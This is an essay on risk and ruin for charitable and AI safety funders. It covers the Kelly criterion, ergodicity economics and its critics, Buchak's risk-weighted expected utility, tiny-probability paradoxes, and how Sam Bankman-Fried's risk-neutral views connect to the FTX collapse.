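The worst full Kelly run lost 98% of the money, even though the bettor never borrowed and no bet had a negative expected return. In a later set of 2,000 runs, the worst run ended with $4. Unlike a funder choosing between research programmes, these bettors also knew their odds exactly.

Ziemba defends Kelly on other grounds. He quotes Harry Markowitz, a founder of modern portfolio theory, who thought it natural to say that one portfolio does better than another "in the long run" if it eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. Markowitz added that this doesn't tell an investor with a finite life which portfolio to choose. Markowitz also showed that Kelly is the best rule in the limit for someone whose utility depends on the growth rate achieved, not final wealth. That is an odd goal for a charity, since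 the people it helps benefit from the money it spends, however fast that money grew.

Ziemba makes the stronger claim that nobody should ever stake more than the Kelly fraction, because doing so lowers both the growth rate and the chance of doubling one's money before losing half of it. Staking more does have both effects, but the funder with η = 0.5 could accept them and still prefer a 38% stake, because it does more good on average. Uncertainty about the odds is a better reason for that funder to stake less. If the true chance of winning is 55% instead of 60%, a 38% stake does almost no more expected good than not betting, and if the chance is lower still, it does less.

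Ziemba also lists investors who used Kelly or seem to have bet as if they did, including Warren Buffett and George Soros. He admits there is no direct proof for those two. A list of famous successes leaves out people who bet the same way and lost.

### Which decisions compound?

Kelly's paper ends with an example in which his rule is wrong. A gambler's wife allows him to bet one dollar a week, but not to reinvest his winnings. Kelly says the gambler should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return. With the 60% bet, he would have about $120 after 100 weeks, give or take $10. If he staked only 20 cents a week and saved the rest of each dollar, he would have about $104. Staking the full dollar leaves him better off in about 97% of cases.

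The odds are the same as before, but a loss no longer reduces what he can bet next week. His winnings add up instead of multiplying, so the law of large numbers applies to the dollars themselves. Kelly wrote that his theory requires the bettor to be able to reinvest profits and vary how much he puts into each bet.

An endowment usually meets both conditions, because this year's investment return determines how much the foundation can invest next year. Thorp's version of the formula for shares divides their expected return above cash by the square of their volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns). Suppose an AI company's shares should beat cash by 5 percentage points a year on average, with a volatility of 50%. The Kelly stake is 0.05/0.5², or 20% of the endowment. A donor with all their wealth in these shares holds five times the Kelly stake. Their wealth would typically fall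 behind cash by about 7.5% a year, even though its average would be higher than if they held cash.

Many Anthropic employees with pledged shares they cannot yet sell are in roughly this position, and they don't currently meet Kelly's second condition.

The Kelly stake isn't necessarily right for an endowment, because the best stake depends on how quickly returns diminish and when the foundation needs the money. Thorp calculates that an investor whose full Kelly portfolio grows at a typical rate of 10% a year must wait 80 years to be 98% sure of having at least the original sum. At half Kelly the wait is about 27 years, which is still too long for a foundation that expects dangerous AI systems within five years.

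The Kelly stake also depends on whose money counts as the bankroll. *On Kelly and altruism* considers donors who share a goal and want their combined funds to grow. If one of them holds 1% of the total and finds a 60% bet that nobody else can take, the Kelly stake is 20% of the shared pool. That is twenty times what she has, so she can stake everything. A donor who holds half of the pool cannot, because half is more than 20%. If everyone finds the same bet, pooling doesn't justify larger stakes, because each donor staking 20% of their own money already adds up to 20% of the pool. The author who would bet GiveWell's budget at 60% odds but not at 51% reports that applying Kelly to all the money promised to effective altruism would have led to the same decisions.

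An organisation's reputation also compounds, though less exactly. A research group that officials trust gets more meetings, better applicants and more funding, and can use these to earn further trust. A scandal reduces all of them together, so the group's later work starts from a lower base. The Kelly formula can't be used to calculate how much reputation to risk, because nobody knows the odds or can stake an exact fraction of a reputation. But if later opportunities depend on the reputation that is left, a group that loses all of it also loses what it could have built on it. That is a reason to avoid gambling an entire reputation, even at very favourable odds, unless the organisation has little future work to lose.

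Cash reserves can work the same way. Tomasik argues that a young charity with only a few willing funders has good reason to avoid financial risk, because it needs steady money to get started and couldn't quickly use a windfall. The danger is smaller with many potential funders, since at least some of them will probably do well.

Most grants are more like the weekly dollar. A foundation that spends $1 million on alignment research gets no money back, even if the research succeeds. If the grant were entered in Kelly's formula as a bet that never pays any money, the best stake would be zero, and no foundation would ever make a grant. A foundation whose donor supplies a fresh budget each year, regardless of how last year's grants turned out, should instead try to do as much expected good as possible with each budget. That can still mean dividing the budget among several grants where returns diminish.

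Some grants do affect later budgets. A fellowship can produce researchers who later train others, and a donor may give less next year after an embarrassing failure. But Kelly still makes little difference to a small grant. A foundation that puts $1 million out of $1 billion into a project is risking 0.1% of its resources, and for stakes that small, maximising expected growth and maximising expected value give nearly the same answer. They differ substantially only when a large share of the budget depends on a single project, or on many projects that could fail together.

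## Does ergodicity economics give a further reason to avoid ruin?

Samuelson objected to the Kelly criterion, arguing that the best stake depends on how much a bettor values being rich or poor. The physicist Ole Peters argued instead, in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), the best-known statement of ergodicity economics, that people should choose whatever makes their wealth grow fastest over time, and that we can work out what that is without knowing anything about their psychology. If he is right, a funder who risks ruin for a higher expected value is making a mathematical mistake, whatever the funder cares about.

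### Peters's coin

Peters's example is a coin toss that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. A player with $100 ends up with $150 or $60, an average of $105, so a player maximizing expected wealth would take the toss. But one head and one tail, in either order, turn $100 into $90. Over many tosses, heads and tails come up about equally often, so a player's wealth typically shrinks by about 5% per toss, since √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95.

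After 100 tosses, players who started with $100 have $13,150 on average, but the median player has 52 cents, and only 14% have more than they started with. As in Kelly's game, a few very lucky players account for most of the average.

Physicists call a quantity ergodic if following one system for a long time gives the same average as looking at all its possible states at once. Wealth in this game isn't ergodic, because the average across players rises 5% per toss while each player's own wealth shrinks by about 5% per toss in the long run. Peters thinks economists went wrong by relying on the average across players, because no one can collect the winnings of copies of himself in parallel universes ("I do not live spread out across a multiverse"). In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann concluded that it is not rational for an individual to maximise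 the expected value of a non-ergodic quantity.

Proponents of ergodicity economics recommend maximising the growth rate of wealth instead, which is calculated differently for different games. If wins and losses are fixed sums, the player should maximise expected dollars. If they are percentages of wealth, which compound, the player should maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. The same person will therefore look bold in the first game and timid in the second. Peters suggests that people who seem to differ in their attitude to risk may really differ in their circumstances.

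The second rule is the Kelly criterion, as Peters acknowledges. His coin toss looks so bad because the player has to stake all his wealth each time. A player who could choose his stake would bet a quarter of his wealth and gain about 0.6% per toss. If he bet more than half, his wealth would shrink over time. The example is a case of overbetting, which a gambler could avoid by following the Kelly criterion, without knowing about ergodicity.

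Peters accepts one exception: the average across players is meaningful for a group that pools its money. If two players split their combined wealth equally after every toss, they lose only 0.2% per toss. Three players gain 1.6%, and ten gain about 4%. Donors who share a goal could do something similar, since a dollar is worth the same to a charity whoever gives it. But they would have to share throughout the game, not just add up what is left at the end, and their investments would have to rise and fall independently, which wouldn't happen if they all owned the same AI stock.

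### Does expected utility assume ergodicity?

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, replied that expected utility theory never assumed ergodicity. The theory can guide a one-off choice, and it doesn't require anyone to receive the average outcome. A doctor with one patient should prefer a drug with a 90% chance of a cure to one with a 60% chance, even though the patient will either be cured or not. The classic arguments for the theory start from conditions on a person's preferences, such as consistency, and don't involve parallel universes or averages over time.

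The theory can also handle repeated gambles. Two tosses of Peters's coin amount to a single gamble with a 25% chance of gaining 125%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of losing 64%. Anyone with a utility function can evaluate that gamble, or the equivalent one for 100 tosses. If extra money is worth less to them the more they have, they may well turn it down.

Doctor and his colleagues then describe a case in which maximising growth leads to a terrible choice. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving a thousandth of a cent. The second multiplies it by 10 every round, but each time there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it instead divides it by an astronomically large number. Nearly everyone would choose the second, which gives a 99.97% chance of ending with $10 million. But the unlikely loss is so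 large that the first process has the higher average growth rate.

More rounds don't help a defender who says that three are too few for growth rates to matter. The disaster takes about 7,000 rounds to become more likely than not, and by then someone who chose the steady loss would have had a cent or less since the second round. The example is just as awkward for anyone with a logarithmic utility function, who would make the same choice. Expected utility theory allows other utility functions, but Peters's theory requires the logarithm whenever wealth changes multiplicatively.

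The economists also object that people care about more than their final wealth, because they spend money along the way and want to avoid large temporary drops in income. A foundation that pays researchers' salaries has the same concern. Some outcomes a foundation cares about, such as a treaty or a solution to alignment, also have no growth rate, even though its endowment does.

Peters published a short reply the same year. He had already explained in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) that he rejects averages over possible outcomes because how someone fares in a parallel universe is irrelevant to them, and what matters is whether their decisions build up wealth over time. That is a reason to think about the long run, but it doesn't show that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. The doctor's patient will also experience only one of the possible outcomes, and the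 90% drug is still the better choice.

### The exchange with Ford and Kay

The economist Toda (2023) was harsher, calling ergodicity economics pseudoscience and complaining that Peters never defines the problem he is trying to solve. The charge of pseudoscience goes too far, since Peters made a prediction about behaviour that experimenters could test.

Matthew Ford and John Kay made a more careful case in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023). They see the theory as traditional growth maximisation "with a new metaphysical justification", and argue that nobody can build a general theory of choice under uncertainty without psychology. If a game goes on forever, the growth rate of each option is certain, so picking the highest is no harder than choosing $2 over $1. But real games end, so people have to decide how much risk they can stand.

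In *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023), Oliver Hulme, Peters and nine colleagues answered that Ford and Kay had misunderstood ergodicity economics. They said that uncertainty is large in the situations the theory covers, and that experiments had found behaviour that the theory predicts but expected utility theory doesn't.

After 100 tosses of Peters's coin, nearly three-quarters of players have tossed between 45 and 55 heads. Their wealth has shrunk by between 0.7% and 9.4% per toss, a fairly narrow range, but they have anywhere from half a cent to $50 left of their original $100. So Hulme and his colleagues are right that plenty of uncertainty remains. Ford and Kay can fairly reply that this is why psychology matters, because two people may feel differently about such a range without either making a mathematical mistake.

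Ford and Kay (2024), in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, wrote that the eleven authors had misread them and that their criticism "remains unanswered". They seem to be right on the question of how people should choose, because neither the amount of uncertainty nor the experiments can explain why it would be irrational to prefer a safer result with slower growth.

Critics had also asked which standard conditions on rational preference Peters meant to reject. *Expected Growth Criterion* (Lawson, 2022) helps answer this by stating the conditions a person's preferences must meet to count as maximising time-average growth. These conditions help clarify what Peters's rule commits people to, but they don't show that everyone ought to follow it.

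### The Copenhagen experiment

*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Hulme and colleagues, 2021) tested how people actually choose between gambles. Eighteen people in Copenhagen played two games, starting each with about $150 and making 312 choices between pairs of coin tosses in each game. In one game, the tosses added or subtracted fixed amounts, such as a gain of $40 or a loss of $30. In the other, they changed the player's wealth by a percentage. For example, one toss might gain 100% or lose 70%, and the alternative might gain 30% or lose 20%. The first has the higher expected value, but over many tosses it shrinks a player's wealth by about 23% per toss, while the second makes it grow by 2%.

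The researchers used these choices to estimate each player's η, which here measures how quickly extra money loses value to that person. Peters's theory predicts an η of 0 in the additive game and 1 in the percentage game. All 18 players were more cautious in the percentage game than in the additive game, and the estimates were roughly as predicted.

Peters regards this as evidence against expected utility theory, which he says predicts that a person's η will be the same in both games. Doctor and his colleagues disagree, because the players' payment depended only on their final total. The experimenters calculated that total from ten of the 312 rounds, drawn at random, and kept it between zero and about $560. Someone with a single utility function for that total could sensibly treat a small fixed bet differently from a bet on a share of everything. Percentages are also harder to work out in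 one's head, and people tend to be more cautious when they are unsure of the odds. The players had extra reason to be unsure because, according to *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, they had to choose under time pressure and saw images instead of amounts of money.

In a later experiment, *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, researchers tried to answer such criticisms. One concern was that players in the original study might have been guessing, because they could see neither their wealth nor the sums at stake. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance and again found estimates centred on 0 and 1, which makes it much less likely that the first result was a fluke. After allowing for the type of game, they also found stable differences between people, and concluded that a complete theory must account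 for both the game and these differences. This partly supports the economists, who had always said that psychology matters.

The results suggest that people adjust to compounding without needing a formula, at least in a laboratory. Donors may therefore need less teaching about Kelly than one would expect. But the results don't show how donors should choose, because people's habits can be mistaken. Doctor and his colleagues note that people routinely underestimate exponential growth. The players were also gambling for their own benefit with money they had just received. None of them had to weigh a risk to an organisation, or decide whether a second life saved matters as much as the first.

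### When a loss ends the game

One essay applies Peters's ideas to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future should be a major priority. It discusses a puzzle that the economist Tyler Cowen posed to the philosopher William MacAskill. Pressing a button has a 90% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10% chance of ending the world, so each press multiplies expected happiness by 1.8. In the essay's simulation of 500 worlds that kept pressing, the last one ended after 59 rounds. The essay concludes that expected value misrepresents such games because it doesn't account for what happens when people repeat them.

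This is partly right. Ruin is an absorbing loss, meaning that it also takes away all later opportunities, and small chances of it accumulate. The essay gives the example of funding laboratories that collect dangerous viruses to develop vaccines. A grantmaker who assessed each grant separately could easily miss the combined risk of starting a pandemic.

Expected value can account for an absorbing loss, meaning one that can't be reversed, as long as the outcomes include everything that the loss prevents. Suppose a research group can run either a safe or a risky project in each of the next two years. The safe project does 10 units of good. The risky one has a 60% chance of doing 20 units and a 40% chance of doing none and closing the group permanently. For a single year the risky project is better, with an average of 12 units. But over both years, choosing the risky project each time averages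 19.2 units, compared with 20 for the safe one, because closing in the first year also loses the second year's work.

| Plan | Expected good, year 1 | Expected good, year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, then safe | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Safe, then risky | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Risky, then safe | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Risky, then risky | 12 | 7.2 | 19.2 |

The group should choose the safe project in the first year and the risky one in the second, when it has no later work to lose. Starting with the risky project gains an expected 2 units in the first year but carries a 40% chance of losing the 12 units expected in the second, an expected loss of 4.8 units. A group that is risk-neutral about value gets this answer from ordinary averaging. To justify the risk in the first year, success that year would have to do about 25 units of good instead of 20, or about 85 if ten more years of similar work lay ahead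 instead of one.

The essay also argues that extinction should count as an infinite loss, because it would wipe out all future generations. Infinite values cause problems for expected value, but those problems are unrelated to ergodicity. They also don't arise under the essay's own assumption of a constant extinction risk, which makes the expected value of the future finite. If the risk is 1% a year and every year of survival is equally good, the expected future is worth about 100 years. Cutting the risk to 0.1% raises that to about 1,000 years.

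Time-average growth can't be used for that comparison. Losing everything counts as a growth rate of minus infinity, so anyone who follows Peters's rule must refuse every repeated gamble with any chance of total loss. That may work for a gambler who can stop betting. But humanity faces some risk of extinction whatever it does, and over an endless future even a tiny yearly risk makes extinction certain. Every option then has a growth rate of minus infinity, and the rule gives no reason to prefer a 0.1% yearly risk to a 1% risk.

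Pressing Cowen's button still raises expected value when we count the lost future, however, because the prize is as large as the future at stake. A world that pressed it 200 times would have about a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of surviving, but its expected happiness would be about 10⁵¹ times as great as before. Someone who is risk-neutral about value and believes those numbers should keep pressing. Refusing would require doubting the odds or the prize, or being risk-averse about value.

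## Is it reasonable to be risk-averse about how much good is done?

Tyler Cowen also put a gamble of this kind to Sam Bankman-Fried, at much worse odds, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*: a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of everything disappearing. Cowen asked whether he would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried, who had just said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, accepted. When Cowen suggested that he would end up gambling the world out of existence, Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence".

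Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so after 20 rounds it is about 1.49 times its starting value. The chance that anything is left is about 1 in 700,000, and in that case there are about a million Earths. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, later quoted the judge in Bankman-Fried's criminal case, who called him a man "willing to flip a coin" over the survival of life on Earth.

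Diminishing returns to money don't justify refusing this game, because the prize is a second Earth, whose people enjoy their lives as much as we enjoy ours. Bankman-Fried's one caveat was that if the two Earths shared a universe, people from the first might have settled the second anyway, so the copy would add less than a whole Earth's worth of value. Cowen told him to set that aside. Once we stipulate that winning doubles the amount of good, anyone who still refuses needs a different reason.

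### Accepting the gamble or capping the value

Bankman-Fried's answer follows from his risk neutrality, but averages are no longer a clear guide to choosing when the possible payoffs are large enough. He conceded in the same interview that the arithmetic no longer works once infinite happiness is possible. Averages can also fail when the values are finite. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence may support a probability distribution for the value of humanity's future that has no defined average. If so, expected value theory on its own can't rank any real option above any other.

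Another response is that value has an upper limit, so extra Earths eventually add almost nothing. This helps only if the limit takes effect early. Suppose that value rises in proportion to the number of Earths until there are ten, then stops. A player with eight Earths should quit, because doubling them would add only two Earths' worth of value. But the player should still play the first three rounds, even though doing so has an 87% chance of destroying everything. To refuse the first round, someone must think that the second Earth is worth less than 96% as much as the first.

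A limit would also, strangely, make the value of what we do here depend on events in galaxies we can never reach, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. If enough wonderful lives had already been lived far away, the universe would be close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value.

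### Buchak's formula

Buchak leaves the value of each outcome alone and changes how much weight its probability gets. Her method starts with the worst outcome, since the person will get at least that much, and then adds each possible improvement in turn. With the outcomes in order from worst (u₁) to best (uₙ), the risk-weighted expected utility of a gamble is

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

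Here Pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ, and r is a "risk function" that turns this probability into a weight, from 0 for impossible outcomes to 1 for certain ones. If r(P) = P, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A "risk-avoidant" person gives unlikely improvements less weight than their probability, for example by using r(P) = P².

In Buchak's example, a trip to the beach is worth 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. The expected utility is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4. Someone who squares the 0.8 and the 0.4 gets 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12, and would rather do something certain to be worth 3.5.

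The same person would turn down Cowen's game. The worst outcome is worth nothing, so the game's value comes entirely from the 51% chance of two Earths. That scores 0.51² × 2, or 0.52, compared with 1 for keeping the Earth we have. The chance of winning would have to be above 71% for the game to be worth playing once.

### When a cautious donor should diversify

Buchak applies the formula to a donor with $200 and two charities. Each $100 does one or two units of good, depending on how effective the charity turns out to be, and a second $100 to the same charity does as much good as the first. Suppose each charity has a 50% chance of doing two units per $100.

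| How the donor gives $200 | Expected good | Score with squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All to one charity | 3 | 2.50 |
| Half to each, and both are effective or neither is | 3 | 2.50 |
| Half to each, and their effectiveness is independent | 3 | 2.63 |
| Half to each, and exactly one is effective | 3 | 3.00 |

A risk-neutral donor has no reason to prefer one row to another. A risk-avoidant donor should split the money unless the charities are perfectly correlated, and gains most if one works exactly when the other doesn't. She should split it even if one charity is somewhat worse. In the independent case, an even split beats giving everything to the better charity as long as the worse one has more than about a 37% chance of being effective.

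These results assume that nothing else in the world is uncertain. Buchak describes three situations in which a risk-avoidant donor may do better to give everything to one charity. One charity might protect people against a disaster that would otherwise make the worst outcomes worse. Or the rest of the world might be so uncertain that the donor's choice hardly affects the overall spread of outcomes, in which case giving everything to the charity with the higher expected value can be best. Or other donors might already favour one charity heavily, so that the best way to balance the total is to give only to the other. A small donor who thinks that alignment research already gets too large a share of AI safety money could therefore hedge by giving everything to something else.

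Donors may also not know the probabilities. Suppose two research programmes rest on rival models of how AI will develop. Under one model, the first programme has a 75% chance of success and the second has a 25% chance. Under the other, these chances are reversed. A donor who dislikes unknown odds (ambiguity aversion, in decision theory) has a reason to fund both, because an even split has the same expected value whichever model is right.

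### Is extinction the worst outcome?

Buchak finds that risk aversion favours trying to prevent a global catastrophe over buying malaria nets, contrary to the view sometimes expressed that a cautious donor should choose the nets because they are sure to help someone. She compares three programmes with the same expected value. One reliably does a little good, one makes a terrible event less likely, and one makes a wonderful event more likely. A risk-avoidant donor ranks preventing the terrible event first, while a risk-seeking donor prefers the chance of the wonderful one. Only ambiguity aversion can make the reliable programme rank first.

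The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has shown that Buchak's ranking may not favour funding work to prevent extinction, even though it seems to. In his model, humanity could go extinct within a century, have a long happy future or a long miserable one, or have one of many middling futures. In the long happy future, ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years. In the long miserable one, just as many people suffer for just as long, perhaps enslaved by a small elite. Pettigrew gives extinction a probability of 1 in 100, the happy future 1 in 100,000 and the miserable future 1 in 10 million. Preventing extinction makes all the other futures more likely by the same proportion.

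A risk-neutral donor should be keen to prevent extinction, since the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one and as good as the miserable one is bad. A donor whose risk function is P^1.5 is more cautious, but only fairly mildly so, since she would take a sure 36 units of good over a 50% chance of 100. Yet for her, raising the probability of both long futures by 1% adds about three times as much weight to the miserable one as to the happy one. By her standards, preventing extinction therefore makes the prospect worse, and hastening it would make it better.

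Pettigrew suggests that the conclusion may apply to risk-neutral donors too. He argues that someone whose choice could harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them, just as the leader of a roped climbing team should turn back if several climbers would not want to risk a fall, even if most would go on. One critic replies that nobody has found an acceptable way to combine people's attitudes to risk when the choice also determines who will exist.

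Pettigrew admits that he doesn't know what to conclude from this result, and he isn't urging anyone to hasten extinction. One reader took it as evidence against Buchak's theory, because hardly anyone would destroy the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of a dystopia. The result also depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the probability of the miserable future were 1 in 40 million, the donor in the example should help prevent extinction, and no one can estimate such a probability to within a factor of four. The donor should also help prevent extinction if art, knowledge and other achievements make the happy future about three times as good as the miserable one is bad. For a more cautious donor, these numbers would have to change more to reverse the result.

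The argument still shows that "avoid the worst" doesn't necessarily mean "avoid extinction". If survival and extinction were the only possible outcomes, everyone who preferred survival should choose whatever made it most likely, regardless of their attitude to risk. If a third outcome, worse than extinction, is also possible, cautious people have to consider what kind of survival a plan makes likely. Using one well-controlled AI system to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one might reduce the risk of extinction, but it could also give whoever controls that system permanent power over everyone else. A funder who gives extra weight to bad outcomes has more reason to worry about that than a risk-neutral one.

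### Fear of making no difference

Many donors who describe themselves as risk-averse are actually worried that their own gift will achieve nothing. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that this worry can conflict with wanting the world to go well. They imagine a donor choosing between two health charities, each with a 50% chance of doing no net good. Splitting the money could cut the chance that the whole gift is wasted to 25%. This may comfort the donor, but it concerns her own record and doesn't mean the world is any less likely to turn out badly.

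A coin toss makes the conflict clearer. The table shows how much good there is in the world in each case.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| No gift | 10 | 0 |
| Safe gift, which always adds 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Risky gift, which adds 0 on heads and 21 on tails | 10 | 21 |

With the safe gift, the world has an equal chance of ending up with 20 or 10 units of good. With the risky gift, it has an equal chance of 21 or 10. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose the risky gift, however cautious they are. But a donor who is cautious about her own contribution is comparing a certain 10 units with an equal chance of 0 or 21, and may choose the safe gift.

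Two such donors can also defeat each other's aims. Suppose each can either save two lives for certain, with a small harmful side effect, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one will pay off. If both donors gamble, they are certain to save four lives without the side effect. If both take the certain option to avoid personal failure, they save the same four lives but cause the harm twice. Two AI safety funders could make the same mistake if their best projects rested on opposite assumptions and each chose a weaker one to be sure of some success.

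Greaves and colleagues suggest that these donors may really want their own lives to be meaningful, which is understandable but isn't the same as wanting to help. This difference also affects how much weight we should give Buchak's case for splitting donations. That case works best when the donor treats the rest of the world as fixed, and Buchak notes that someone who cares about the difference she makes is doing so. Lewars's warning that a donor with five risky grants will probably have no big success is also about the donor's own record.

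### A defence of ignoring risk

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao grants for the sake of argument that caution about value is permissible, but argues that cautious people should still nearly always act as if they were risk-neutral. In one example, 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody, and the other is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the second. But if disease agencies faced 100 separate outbreaks like this one, always choosing the first response would have less than a 3% chance of saving fewer people overall than always choosing the second. All but the most cautious people would want the agencies to always choose the first.

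Zhao then argues that we should treat each decision as part of such a series. The series can include different kinds of decisions, and it can cover all the decisions one person faces in a lifetime or all those that everyone faces. Someone who prefers the bold policy over the whole series but makes an exception each time will end up with the series of choices she didn't want. She should therefore choose the policy and stick to it. This long-run argument doesn't lead to the Kelly criterion, because lives saved in separate outbreaks add up instead of compounding.

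The argument requires the risks to be independent. If a single coin toss decided all 100 outbreaks, repetition would give a cautious person no reassurance. Zhao concedes that the argument can also fail when one decision matters more than all the others combined, or when someone has few decisions left to make. He also excludes options that wrongly impose risks on other people. In Cowen's game, the stakes dwarf everything else, a loss leaves no later rounds to make up for it, and the player gambles with the lives of everyone on Earth. Zhao's argument therefore gives a foundation good reason to be risk-neutral about hundreds of small, unrelated grants, but much less reason to be so about a project that could itself cause a catastrophe, or about a large group of grants that all depend on the same assumption about AI.

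### Tiny probabilities

If some caution is reasonable in those exceptional cases, we still need to decide how much, and Beckstead and Thomas show that every answer has an unpleasant consequence. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. Each further swap also multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each one looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of living another day.

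A theory can approve of every swap in the series. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless because it means giving up something good and certain for almost no chance of something enormous. A theory can instead reject one of the swaps. They call this timid because no prize, however large, would then make up for a tiny drop in probability. Or a theory can rank each ticket above the one before without ranking the last above the first. This violates transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

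Buchak's formula has the same problem. The person who squares probabilities refuses a 51% chance of two Earths, but she should accept a 51% chance of four, which scores 1.04, compared with 1 for keeping the one Earth. If she considers 20 such rounds as a single plan, it scores about 2.2 times as much as keeping the one Earth, with the same 1 in 700,000 chance of survival. With this kind of caution, a reckless gamble must offer a larger prize to be acceptable, but some prize will always be large enough unless value has a limit.

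Some philosophers propose ignoring very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas reply that any outcome has a tiny probability if we describe it in enough detail, so we would ignore everything under this rule. A better version ignores only the best and worst extremes of the range of outcomes, except to break ties, but they show that this is still timid.

If AI safety donors adopt a rule of ignoring very small probabilities, they must decide whether to apply it to the chance of a catastrophe or to the chance that their own gift prevents one. Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6, which is not negligible, but the chance that a $1,000 gift will prevent one is tiny. If donors ignore probabilities that small, each will conclude that their gift is pointless, even if all their gifts together would substantially reduce the danger.

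## What did Sam Bankman-Fried's rejection of ruin aversion lead to?

When Sam Bankman-Fried accepted Cowen's gamble over the Earth, he controlled two companies that handled billions of dollars of other people's money. Alameda Research traded cryptocurrencies for its own profit, and FTX, which he founded in 2019, was an exchange where customers deposited money to trade. Caroline Ellison, whom he had met at the trading firm Jane Street, became Alameda's chief executive. Both companies collapsed in November 2022.

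### What Bankman-Fried and Ellison said about risk

In 2020 Bankman-Fried explained on Twitter why he would bet more than the Kelly criterion recommends. Constantin quotes the main passages in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*. Bankman-Fried imagined a bettor with $100,000 and a single 10% chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly criterion recommends staking about $10,000, but he said he would stake about $50,000 because his utility was "closer to linear" than logarithmic. Problems such as tropical disease and nuclear war would cost trillions of dollars to fix, so he expected his last dollar to do nearly as much good as his first.

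Bankman-Fried's choice to stake half was more cautious than his explanation implied. Someone with linear utility would stake the whole $100,000. Staking half is best if η, which measures how quickly returns diminish, is about 0.76, closer to the 1 of logarithmic utility than to the 0 of linear utility. In the game with a 60% chance of winning, the best stake at that η is only a little more than the Kelly stake, whereas five times the Kelly stake would be everything the bettor has.

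He sounded bolder in his interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in February 2022 and released that April. He said that doing good has no diminishing returns because "more good is more good". He was less sure about money, but guessed that a donor could give away at least $100 billion before risking running out of good uses for it. Wiblin suggested that gambling $10 billion on an equal chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for a selfish person but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried completely agreed, though Wiblin qualified his own view after the collapse.

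Bankman-Fried gave the founding of FTX as an example. Alameda was already successful, and he thought the exchange had only a 20% chance of succeeding, but that the possible profits made it worth trying. Constantin points out that nobody needs to be an altruist or risk-neutral to like those odds. Most founders would gladly take a one-in-five chance of building a company that brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they had little to lose. Bankman-Fried also gave effective altruist students at Stanford advice that did depend on risk neutrality. He said that if they planned to earn money to give away, the median amount they donated should very likely be close to zero.

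According to Constantin, Ellison also claimed in her writing to accept endless double-or-nothing bets, and treated this as a matter of taste, in which some people like "high leverage" and others "really don't want to lose all of their money".

At Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023, a prosecutor asked Ellison what he had told her about risk. According to a court reporter's summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023), she answered that he approved of large gambles with a positive expected value, and would even flip a coin that might destroy the world if winning made it twice as good. Michigan Public's *She's the star witness against Sam Bankman-Fried. Her testimony was explosive* (2023) reports that he had also said he would accept losing $10 million on tails if he could win slightly more on heads.

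### From customer deposits to prison

Ellison testified that in 2021 Bankman-Fried wanted Alameda to put $3 billion into startups. She modelled the effect on Alameda's finances and warned him that if lenders all asked for their money back at once, the investments would make repaying them much harder or "almost impossible". He told her to go ahead with the investments.

Cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022 and Alameda struggled to repay its loans. Ellison said Bankman-Fried directed her to repay them with FTX customers' money. By late summer Alameda had taken more than $14 billion from customers without their knowledge. When the lender Genesis asked for an up-to-date balance sheet, she prepared seven versions, and he advised her to send one that played down Alameda's debts and played up its holdings of FTT, a cryptocurrency he had created. She also said she had disguised nearly $5 billion in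 personal loans to him and several deputies.

Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits in November, which revealed that $8 billion was missing. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

Ellison had reasons to blame Bankman-Fried, her former boss and boyfriend, as she had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, wrote that her testimony seemed designed to preempt a possible defence argument that Alameda had needed customers' money because she failed to hedge its bets. But the jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

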